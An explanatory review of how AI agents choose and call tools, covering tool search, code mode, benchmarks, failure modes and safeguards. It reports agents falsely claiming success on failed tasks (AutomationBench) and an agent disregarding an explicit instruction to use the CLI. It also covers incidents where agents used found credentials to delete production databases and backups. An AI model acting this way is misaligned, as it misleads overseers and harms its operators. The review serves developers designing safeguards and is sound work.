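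The main experiment added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools to 150 tasks in customer management, finance and travel. With every tool listing in the prompt, GPT-5.4 completed 87.2% of tasks with no extra tools, 86.7% with 1,000 and 83.3% with 1,500. GPT-5.1 fell further, from 75.3% to 65.3%.

For each domain, Zheng and colleagues removed any server related to the tasks, so an agent asked to book a flight might have a thousand extra tools, but none that looked suitable. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, also added unrelated listings, up to a total of 128, and found an average loss of only 2.3% across 14 models. In Gillespie and Perry's catalogue, by contrast, more tools meant more ways to send an email or edit a paragraph.

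Overlap between tools therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least up to about a thousand tools with a strong model. The comparison is imperfect because an agent in GatewayBench could recover from a bad pick and still finish its task, while Gillespie and Perry scored a single choice with a strict measure. Settling the question would require running the same requests with 500 similar tools added and again with 500 unrelated ones, which none of these three studies did. A developer whose agent has two nearly identical email tools would probably gain more by removing one of them than by removing fifty tools for other purposes.

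According to *Tool search tool*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation, Claude starts to get worse at choosing tools when it has 30 to 50 of them. The page gives no data for this, and the threshold presumably depends on how similar the tools are.

Unrelated tools still make an agent more expensive and slower. As the number of irrelevant tools in GatewayBench rose from 0 to 1,500, GPT-5.4's average tokens per turn rose from 8,300 to 233,300 with every tool listed in the prompt, but only from 9,100 to 12,600 when the model had to search for tools. Searching took longer with no irrelevant tools (30 seconds per task instead of 21) but less time with 1,500 (39 seconds instead of 64).

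### Letting the model do the searching

An embedding search on the user's request runs before the model starts work. In a long task, the need for a certain tool may not become clear until the tenth step. Developers can deal with this by letting the model take part in the search.

In hierarchical selection, the model first reads short descriptions of groups of tools and picks one or more groups. It then reads the listings in those groups and picks a tool. Whoever defines the groups has a lot of influence, but the model makes both choices. If it picks the wrong group and has no way to go back, it can't reach the right tool. In Gillespie and Perry's version, the model picked an average of 1.2 groups, and its picks included a right group 83% of the time.

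Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a search tool that the model can call whenever it wants. With Anthropic's, the Tokyo question from the first section would go like this:

1. The developer sends all the listings but marks most of them as deferred. Claude's prompt contains only the search tool and the few listings that aren't deferred.
2. Claude calls the search tool with a query such as "weather".
3. Anthropic's software looks for matches in the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, and returns up to five by default.
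4. The software adds the full listings of those tools to the conversation, and Claude calls `get_weather`.

Claude writes the query, ordinary software finds candidate tools, and Claude picks from them. The software can match patterns of characters or use BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Developers can also supply their own search, such as one based on embeddings. The catalogue can hold up to 10,000 deferred tools. If nothing matches, Claude gets an empty list instead of an error. It may then try other words, or wrongly conclude that no such tool exists.

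OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a design closer to hierarchical selection. The model starts with the name and description of each tool group or MCP server, then chooses which to load. OpenAI recommends fewer than ten functions per group. Developers can also have their own application do the lookup, which gives them full control over what the model finds. Both companies add newly found listings after the text the model has already read, so developers keep the discount for repeated text.

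Several coding agents have their own versions of tool search. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven such agents, Codex defers loading MCP tools by default and searches them with BM25. Hermes switches to search only when the listings from MCP servers and plugins would fill more than 10% of the context window.

Gillespie and Perry compared several of these methods on their 584 tools, using GPT-5.4:

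| Method | Who or what narrows the list | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on the user's request | Software | 32.8% |
| No shortlist | Nobody | 42.1% |
| Hierarchical selection | Model | 47.9% |
| OpenAI's tool search | Model picks groups, OpenAI's software loads tools | 50.3% |
| Embeddings | Software | 52.5% |
| Oracle lists | Researchers, who know the answers | 68.8% |

Shortlisting tools with BM25 did worse than using no shortlist. Gillespie and Perry explain that workplace tools share much of their vocabulary, so matching words doesn't distinguish them. The result may not apply to Anthropic's BM25 search, where Claude writes the query, because the software in this test searched with the user's own words. "Let everyone know I'm running late" might share no useful words with a Slack tool's listing, whereas a model could search for "Slack message".

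The companies' own figures are more favorable. In Anthropic's internal tests on large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic also says tool search typically cuts the tokens used for tool listings by over 85%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports a 47% cut in total tokens, with no change in accuracy, on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers. That total includes the tools' results, so the two reductions aren't comparable.

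Searching for tools is also a skill that weaker models may lack. With no irrelevant tools present, GPT-5.1 completed an average of 75.3% of GatewayBench's tasks when it could read every listing, but only 47.5% when it had to search. With one gateway it completed only 23.3%, because it skipped search steps and called tools it had made up. For GPT-5.4 the two averages were 87.2% and 85.1%, a gap of only 2.1 percentage points.

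Tool search reduces the bill by less than it reduces token use. Partee and colleagues at Arcade, which sells a gateway with tool search, gave agents the same 100 tools either as a fixed list or through search, on tasks that involved several workplace apps. Search cut input tokens by 17% in Codex and 40% in Claude Code, but cut the bill by only 5.5% and 22%, because most of the removed tokens were repeated ones billed at a low rate. The agents completed about as many tasks either way. In Codex, tasks with one search typically used 28% fewer input tokens than with the fixed list, while tasks with three searches used 32% more. The researchers estimate that a fixed list is cheaper below about 25 to 28 tools. Anthropic suggests considering tool search from 10 tools, which looks too early on these figures if the only aim is to save money.

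### A tool that the search misses

As with LangChain's tool selector, the model can't choose a tool that the search leaves out. This matters most for requests that need several tools. If a request needs six tools and the search has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it finds all six only 53% of the time. Researchers therefore distinguish recall, the average share of needed tools that a search finds, from completeness, the share of requests for which it finds every one.

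Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, tested ways to retrieve tools on 345 requests from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which a typical request needs six of 456 APIs. In one method, a language model splits the request into parts and software searches for each part. The top 16 results contained 41.7% of the needed APIs on average, but all of them for only 3.5% of requests.

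No method that worked without training and used at most one language-model call found the complete set for more than 10% of requests. COLT, a search system trained on 90 example requests for the same APIs, found the complete set for 32.8%. AnyTool, in which language models explore the catalogue app by app, did so for 30.1% without training, but it typically needed 31 model calls and about five minutes per request.

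Zhang then had an agent attempt 60 of the tasks with only COLT's 16 results. When those included everything needed, it succeeded on 21 of 21 tasks. When something was missing, it succeeded on 2 of 39. Those 39 tasks may have been harder, so Zhang also ran them with exactly the right APIs, and the agent then completed 26. Most of the failures were therefore due to the search. (Zhang didn't test showing the agent all 456 APIs, which would have taken about 65,000 tokens and fit in the model's context window.)

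AnyTool usually found the API that the request was about but stopped before finding the ones that supply its inputs. The shop's agent could fail in the same way if a search for "refund" returned `issue_refund` but not `look_up_order`, which the agent needs when the customer hasn't given an order number. The developer can prevent this by always including `look_up_order`, as in the LangChain version. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most frequently used tools in the prompt. COLT, by contrast, ranked 58% of the APIs it missed between 17th and 50th place, so a longer shortlist would have included them.

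Arcade's search did much better in Partee and colleagues' experiment, where the first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 Codex sessions. But it was searching only 100 tools. On a public benchmark with 44,453 tools, it put everything a request needed in its top ten 45.2% of the time. When the first search in a Codex session missed a tool, it was usually because the agent had split up the task badly and hadn't asked for that tool, and seldom because of the ranking.

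### Writing a script instead of separate calls

Shortlisting reduces the listings in the prompt, but tool results take up space too. Code mode deals mainly with the results. Anthropic, which calls it programmatic tool calling, gives the example of a manager who asks which team members went over their travel budget. With separate calls, Claude would fetch the expenses of 20 people, read more than 2,000 items and add them up itself. In code mode, it writes a script, roughly like this:

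```python
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person["level"])["travel_limit"]
    total = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    if total > limit:
        print(person["name"], total, limit)
```

The process has four steps:

1. The runtime gives the model a short description of each tool as a Python function, called a stub.
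2. The model writes a script that calls some of these functions.
3. The runtime runs the script in a sandbox and executes each tool call as the script reaches it.
4. The model reads only what the script prints, here the names of two or three people.

The model still selects the tools, but it selects them while writing the script, before it has seen any results. The script's logic then determines how many times each tool runs. Code mode alone doesn't reduce the number of tool listings, so developers often combine it with search.

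Not every model writes scripts well. Patel and colleagues compared scripts with ordinary calls on 309 requests from BFCL. Of the 14 models, 11 did as well or better with scripts, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with them, mostly because incorrectly written line breaks crashed their scripts. Scripts help most when there are many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out calls when it had to make about 70 at once, but with a script it made all 100.

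Rai's experiment, from November 2026, tested code mode in an MCP gateway. He preregistered the main analysis. Three open models attempted 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools, using four designs:

- **Plain:** all the listings are in the prompt, and the model makes ordinary calls.
- **Router:** a small trained model picks a few tools, and the main model makes ordinary calls.
- **Code:** the main model searches for stubs and writes scripts.
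- **Router and code:** the small model picks the stubs, and the main model writes scripts.

These are the success rates:

| Model | Plain | Router | Code | Router and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 82.4% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 86.6% | 89.1% | 93.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 56.3% | 55.5% | 67.2% |

Code mode raised Qwen's success rate from 0.857 to 0.992 and cut its token use by 84%, from 26,602 to 4,362 per task. Nemotron also improved clearly. Gemma used 70% fewer tokens, but its gain in success rate was too small to distinguish from chance.

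The code design also included a search tool, so comparing it with the plain design doesn't show how much the scripts contributed. The two designs with a router make a better comparison because they differ mainly in how the model calls the tools. Scripts did better there too, for all three models. But the 119 tasks came from 21 templates, and once Rai allowed for this, only Qwen's improvement remained statistically significant.

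Rai had expected the combination of router and code to beat code alone. To compare them, he used a score that also counts cost:

$$U = \text{success} - 0.01 \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{1000} - 0.002 \times \text{seconds}$$

On this scale, 10,000 extra tokens cancel out a gain of 10 percentage points in the success rate. After he added another 119 tasks, the router lowered the score by 0.028 for Qwen and raised it by 0.099 for Gemma and 0.109 for Nemotron, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The router may help weaker models, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. For Qwen, which already succeeded on nearly every task, the router's main effect was a delay of more than a second.

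A router can also make an agent perform worse when it misses a tool. In exploratory runs with 2,000 tools, the first stage of the router's search found only 44% of the tools it needed. Rai at first let the agent keep asking for more tools, and each request added long listings to the prompt. The agent completed 4 of 10 tasks, taking an average of 223 seconds. After he limited these requests and let the agent search the whole catalogue for stubs, it completed 9 of 10 in an average of 16 seconds. Code mode without a router also completed 9 of 10, in about 6 seconds.

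The stubs' descriptions of each tool's results affected success more than the router did. The travel script above works only if the model uses the correct field name, `amount`, for each expense. When Rai removed these descriptions, Gemma's success rate in code mode fell from 89.1% to 66.4% and Nemotron's from 55.5% to 16.0%, both well below their results with plain calls. Qwen's barely changed, at 97.5%. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and refined them on similar tasks, so ordinary documentation might help less.

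MCP lets a server declare the format of a tool's results, but many providers don't. None of the 257 MCP tools in another of Zhang's tests came with such a declaration. A developer who wants to use code mode with other people's tools may therefore have to run them first and write down what they return.

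## What goes wrong when the model picks badly, and what limits the harm?

Suppose the shop's agent makes two mistakes while it handles the leaking kettle. It first calls `refund_order`, a tool that doesn't exist. The runtime returns an error, the model calls `issue_refund` instead, and the customer never finds out. But the model has also misread order 4471 as 4417. Order 4417 exists and arrived last week, so the refund goes to a stranger, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way.

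The wrong order number does more harm than the invented tool, because the shop loses the price of somebody else's order and no error message appears. The invented tool causes a delay of only a second or so.

### How each decision can fail

Each of the five decisions from the first section can go wrong in its own way:

| Decision | Mistake | Example | Does an error appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools are in the candidate set? | The needed tool is absent | A tool search finds `issue_refund` but not `look_up_order` | Often not, if the model works around the gap |
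| Call any tool? | A needless or missing call | The agent says a parcel is on its way without tracking it | No |
| Which one? | The wrong tool | A web search finds last week's weather for Tokyo | Usually not |
| Which one? | An invented tool | `refund_order` | Yes, if the runtime receives it as a call |
| With what arguments? | A wrong value | Order 4417 | Only if code can tell that the value is wrong |
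| Continue or stop? | Stopping too soon, or not stopping | The agent refunds the kettle and forgets the mugs | Not for stopping too soon; a step limit exposes a loop |

A bug can also make tools unavailable to an agent. In April 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported in *Cursor-agent CLI* that an update had stopped the editor's command-line agent from calling MCP tools. In identical tests, the old version made three MCP calls and the new one made none. The agent instead used the shell, a general tool for running commands, and automated tests that relied on MCP calls broke without warning.

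Omitted calls can cause more failures than wrong ones. In the simulated customer-service tasks of *LedgerAgent* (2026), 70.3% of failures came from required actions the agent never took, and 20.4% came from actions with wrong arguments. Retail agents often agreed to change several items, ran into a payment problem, and passed the customer to a human even though there was a permitted way to finish the job. Wrong arguments were more common in airline tasks, where they caused 33.9% of failures.

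*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, lists seven recurring kinds of tool-call error. Three of them concern arguments, which can have the wrong name, type or value. A schema check catches wrong names and types. The review also describes a study in which, when the user hadn't supplied a value, models tended to make up a plausible one, like the guessed city in the Tokyo example.

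Agents can also stop too early. According to a 2025 bug report, *Cursor Agent Exits Tool-Call Loop on MCP Tool Error*, Cursor's agent ended the whole task as soon as one MCP tool returned an error. The runtime may have been at fault, since a model can't try another tool once the loop has ended.

### Errors that show and errors that don't

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how much an error message helps an agent notice a faulty tool call. The test used 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL, and in some runs software introduced a fault into one tool call. Three of the four types of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth silently changed the result, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A separate language model, which wasn't told which runs contained a fault, then judged from what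 the agent wrote next whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

The six models reacted to 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message and 58.8% of the silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so the 58.8% overstates how well they detect silent faults.

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a related model that answers without reasoning first. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and both groups recovered about equally well. The reasoning models may have noticed more problems than this, because a fault that an agent noticed but didn't mention counted as missed. Asking two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and the best current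 models may do better.

Models sometimes need to trust a tool over their own memory, so simply making them distrust tools more would be a mistake. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this skill with 750 tasks in which a tool returned a value that contradicted what the model probably remembered, and the correct response was to believe the tool. Most models rarely ignored the result, but Llama-3.1-8B did so 30.4% of the time.

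A model that receives a surprising number has much the same evidence in both experiments. Sometimes the context is enough to tell whether the number is right, as when a car's fuel reading exceeds the tank's capacity. Otherwise, the model needs a second source, or the developer needs code that checks whether the value is possible.

After a silent error, an agent tends to report success confidently. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a test of office work, grades the records and emails an agent leaves behind and ignores the agent's own account of them. It found that Claude Opus declared success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. A developer who counts failures by reading the agents' own reports will miss most of them. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images, half of GPT-5.4's failures were tasks where it followed the right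 procedure but got the information wrong.

### How often do current models fail?

Current models fail on roughly one task in eight on some tests and half the tasks on others, mainly because the tests define success differently:

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ToolFailBench, July 2026 | Calling the needed tool and using its result | Grok-4.3: 86.3% |
| MCP-Atlas, October 2026 | An answer that covers at least 75% of the expected facts | Muse Spark 1.1: 88.1% |
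| AutomationBench, December 2026 | Every required change made and no forbidden one | 43% to 68%, depending on the business area |

Scale Labs wrote the 1,000 tasks in the MCP-Atlas benchmark, which uses 36 real MCP servers. Most tasks need three to six tool calls, and the model gets 10 to 25 tools to choose from, including some that are plausible but unsuitable. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 85.8%, both within the margin of error of first place. An answer can still pass with one wrong fact out of four.

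Scale Labs also sorted the failures by cause, apparently when the best model was Claude Opus 4.5, with a pass rate of 62.3%. On average, models called no tool in 36.0% of failures, stopped partway in 25.8% and used wrong parameters in 14.2%. These proportions may have changed since then. In ToolFailBench, though, even the best model's main problem was skipping the tool, which it did in 11.8% of tasks, while it ignored the tool's result in 1.7%.

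AutomationBench is harder because its simulated companies contain traps. In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. Three companies have names that start with "Meridian". A spreadsheet gives two exchange rates, and the €120,000 deal is worth $156,000 at the newer rate but $132,000 at the older one. An email explains which team to notify, but another outdated row would send the notice to the wrong team. An agent could therefore fail even if it chose the right tools and made only valid calls.

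The top score in April 2026 was 9.9%. By December, the best results ranged from 43.3% in human resources, by GPT-6.2 Astra, to 68.0% in marketing and operations, by Gemini 4 Neon. (Each area's figure uses the best model and setting for that area.)

Much of the difficulty seems to be working out which calls to make. When Shepard and Salimans gave models a hint sheet with the right API endpoints and clues about the parameters, even small models scored around 80 to 100%. On simple tasks with explicit instructions, Claude Haiku scored 97%.

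Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* gives partial credit on the same kind of task. Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives but scored 79.3% because it lost credit for violations, such as emailing people who shouldn't have received a message. Some much weaker models, including Gemma 3 27B, had no violations, presumably because they got very little done.

BFCL, the older test that several earlier experiments drew on, is now less useful for comparing the latest models. The highest score on the October 2026 list in LLM Reference's *BFCL* was 77.5% and dated from April. The test's current version gives 40% of the weight to agent tasks such as web search, so its overall scores aren't comparable with scores for single calls.

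Small differences on these leaderboards mean little. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an analysis of four families of tool-calling benchmarks in which automatic graders disagreed with humans 18.5% of the time and repeated runs of one setup differed by 18.9 points. AutomationBench should be steadier because it grades with ordinary code, and Zapier reports that repeated runs usually differ by less than one point.

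### Does reasoning make models invent tools?

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, wrote requests for 296 tools and then withheld the tool each one needed. In one test the model had no tools at all, and in the other it had a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. In both, the model should have said that it couldn't do the task. The table shows how often it made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one:

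| Model | No tools | One irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Same model, trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Same model, trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

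The second and third rows use the same training data and the same reward, so the comparison looks like strong evidence against reasoning. Training on school math problems without tools also made the model invent more tools.

However, the model that reasoned also learned its tool-use task much better. Its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other version reached only 0.28. Part of the difference may come from learning more thoroughly to call tools, whether or not it reasoned first. The results for Qwen3-8B with no tools differ by only about four requests out of 296. In the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt for reasoning models included an instruction to think and then call functions, which does little to encourage them to decline.

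The experiment shows that one kind of reasoning training can make a small model invent tools far more often, but not that this must happen in larger models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on the company's own test, the rate of misleading claims about what the model can do was 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models reason, so better training can apparently reduce the problem.

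When Yin and colleagues told their own model not to use tools it didn't have, the first rate fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training the model to prefer honest answers over invented ones lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

An invented tool is fairly harmless if the model sends the runtime a proper call, because the name matches no available tool and the runtime rejects the call. It is more dangerous for the model to write both the call and a made-up result into its answer. A user who asks for the time in a small town then gets a time that no tool looked up.

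### Told to use one tool, the agent used another

An agent can also pick an existing tool that the developer told it not to use. CircleCI, whose software builds and tests code, added a button that copies a prompt for diagnosing a failed run. The prompt told the user's agent to use CircleCI's command-line interface (CLI), where a single command fetches everything the agent needs. More customers clicked the button than ran the command.

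Sandoval (2026), in *When MCP is present, it always wins*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 to find the reason. The task was to diagnose a failed run without fixing it. He varied whether the agent had the CLI, CircleCI's MCP server, its web API or some combination, and whether the prompt told it to use the CLI. The experiment had 270 runs, 27 in each of ten conditions.

When the MCP server was available, the agent almost always used it, even when the prompt told it to use only the CLI. Without the MCP server, it preferred the API, explaining that the API returned structured data and didn't require logging in to the CLI. The CLI was already logged in and could also return structured data, but the prompt hadn't mentioned either fact. After Sandoval added both facts and example commands to the prompt, the share of sessions that used the CLI rose from 0% to 100%. The agent still preferred the MCP server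 whenever it had one.

Sandoval thinks MCP has an advantage because its tool listings are already in the prompt, while the CLI gets only a prose description. That is plausible, but he didn't test it by giving the CLI its own listing. The results also cover only one model, one task and one company's products. They concern which tool the agent picked, so they don't show that using MCP made its diagnoses worse.

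Even so, the developer gave an explicit instruction and the agent did something else. Disconnecting the MCP server would have been a more reliable way to stop the agent from using it.

The experiment also shows that an agent's candidate set can be wider than its list of tools. If an agent has a tool as general as a shell, its options include anything its credentials allow. For example, it can use an access token to call a web API that nobody listed as a tool.

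### Do errors compound?

By the rough estimate in the LangChain section, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only 36% of 20-step tasks, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. The estimate treats the steps as independent and every mistake as final, but real agents can fix some of theirs. If each step works with probability $p$ and the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors, it completes $n$ steps with probability

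$$\big(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

Making an error visible can be nearly as valuable as preventing it. With $p = 0.95$ and $n = 20$, repairing 90% of errors raises the success rate from 36% to 90%. If half the errors are silent and go unrepaired, while the agent still repairs 90% of the visible ones, $r$ falls to 0.45 and the success rate to 57%.

The steps aren't independent either. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 95% per step, but it completes 56% of the 20-step tasks, because its mistakes are concentrated in the same tasks.

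Kraishan's experiment gives some idea of how well agents recover from faults. With no faults, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, a run matched a fault-free one 59.6% of the time, and the figure was 59.2% after a renamed parameter. If one failed call ruined the task, both figures would be close to zero. Only a missing tool clearly did lasting damage, lowering the figure to 39.9%.

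These faults were easy to recover from because each happened once and later calls worked normally. They also came from outside the agent, whereas an agent that picks the wrong tool because it has misunderstood the request will probably misunderstand it again on the next try. Runs with a silently changed result still matched 60.4% of the time, but Kraishan compared only the final state of the simulated systems, so an agent could have passed while telling the user something false.

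Recovery also depends on matching the response to the error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) distinguish errors after which the model should repeat the same call, such as a dropped connection, from errors that require a corrected argument and errors after which it should stop, such as a refused permission. When an error was temporary, five of six open models repeated the call at most 37% of the time.

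They then had software restate the error in a new message, with a sentence of advice such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. LangChain, Google and OpenAI offer developers code for handling tool errors, but Woo and colleagues surveyed such code in October 2026 and found no controlled test of whether any of it worked.

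Retrying a tool call can repeat an action that already succeeded. If `issue_refund` times out, the payment may have gone through, so a second call could pay the customer twice. The usual solution is to attach a unique identifier to the refund so that the payment service can recognize the repeat and ignore it.

### Deleted databases

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live production database of a startup called PocketOS. Smith (2026) reports in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent was running in Cursor on a Claude Opus model and doing a routine task. It found an access key in the company's code, used the key to reach the database, and deleted the database along with the backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, also reports that the deletion took nine seconds, which left no time for anyone to step in.

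In July, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) described reports that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security software, counts 188 cases of agents causing harm with no attacker involved. The count can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many calls agents made without incident.

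Each of these incidents involved a bad choice and excessive permission. In the July case, the model chose the wrong system, but it could destroy the database only because its credentials worked on the production system and allowed deletion. If the credentials had worked only on the test system, the same mistake would have produced an error message.

One can write the expected harm from a call as

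$$P(\text{bad call}) \times P(\text{it runs} \mid \text{bad call}) \times \text{damage}$$

A better model or a clearer tool listing makes bad calls rarer. Checks and approvals reduce the chance that a bad call goes through, and narrower permissions and backups mostly reduce the damage if it does. Of these three factors, damage varies the most, from the price of a kettle to the loss of a company's entire database, so a developer can often achieve more by limiting what a call can do than by making bad calls a little rarer.

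OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, calls this kind of risk "excessive agency" and identifies three causes: tools that can do more than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, and high-impact actions that run without anyone's approval.

### Which safeguard catches which mistake?

No single safeguard would have caught everything in these examples:

| Safeguard | In the shop | What it still lets through |
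|---|---|---|
| Narrower tools | `issue_refund` accepts only an order number | A refund for the wrong order |
| Least privilege | The agent's key can read orders but not delete them | Bad calls that are within its job |
| Argument checks | Code confirms that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in | Wrong values that code can't compare with anything |
| Human approval | An employee confirms refunds above $100 | Small refunds, and mistakes the employee overlooks |
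| Preview | The approval screen shows the buyer, the item and the price | Mistakes in details that the screen leaves out |
| Undo | The shop holds each refund for an hour before it pays | Mistakes that nobody notices within the hour |

Giving the model simpler or fewer tools can also help it choose well. In AutomationBench, agents normally search about 500 API endpoints. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 9.6% of tasks that way, 12.8% with Zapier's own simpler tools, and 14.3% when it had only the tools that the task required. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 1.5% to 3.8%. However, the developer has to know in advance what a task requires, and if she leaves out a needed tool, the model can't choose it.

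**Least privilege** means giving the agent only the permissions that its job requires. AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* describes two limits in one commercial product. A company can restrict which apps and actions its agents use, and the connected account's permissions also limit every action. The second limit does little if an employee connects an account that can do everything, so a separate account for the agent is safer. Developers should also keep other keys out of the agent's reach. The agent at PocketOS used a key it found in the code, and restricting its official tools wouldn't have prevented that.

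**Argument checks** are probably the best way to catch the misread order number. The shop already knows who sent the message, so a line of code can compare that person with the buyer on order 4417. If they don't match, the tool returns an error, so the mistake doesn't go unnoticed and the model can read the number again. This kind of check can't catch an outdated exchange rate unless the code can look up the date.

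**Human approval** can catch mistakes that code can't detect. LangChain has middleware that pauses calls to tools the developer selects until someone approves, edits or rejects them. MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, which an application can use to decide when to ask for approval. But an application shouldn't rely on marks from an untrusted server.

When people have to approve many calls, they stop reading them. Suppose an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and one call in 1,000 is wrong. At five seconds each, the employee spends 25 minutes a day clicking "approve" and sees a bad call about every three days. She probably wouldn't notice it. Asking only about refunds above $100 might leave ten requests a day, few enough to check properly, but a mistaken $38 refund would go through. Approval also works badly without a good **preview** of the call. "Refund order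 4417?" looks fine to anyone who doesn't remember the correct order number, while "Refund Ms. Tanaka $210 for a desk lamp?" looks wrong next to a complaint about a kettle.

Software can also do the reviewing. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior. The reviewer cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 22.0% to 4.3%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. Switching from Sol to the newer Astra helped somewhat more than adding the reviewer to Sol. OpenAI was testing its own products, but the reviewer's smaller effect on Astra makes sense, because a better model leaves fewer obvious mistakes to catch.

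OpenAI warns that its safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may get to review a paused action, but in the API the task stops. Developers using the API have to plan for tasks that stop partway, such as one that refunds a customer but never sends a reply.

**Undo** can limit the harm even when no one recognizes the mistake in advance. Developers can restore database records, provided the key the agent uses can't also delete the backups, and a shop can cancel a payment if it holds payments before sending them. Undo doesn't work for an email that someone has already read.

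Safeguards can also push an agent towards a worse tool. If a check blocks `look_up_order`, the agent might search old emails instead and find an outdated address. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a reviewer's refusal, even when that was possible and the task couldn't otherwise be completed. Other agents might try, and even a permitted fallback can give a worse answer. The Cursor user found the missing MCP calls by comparing logs from two versions. Developers can catch such changes routinely by recording which tools each task normally uses and raising an alert when one disappears.
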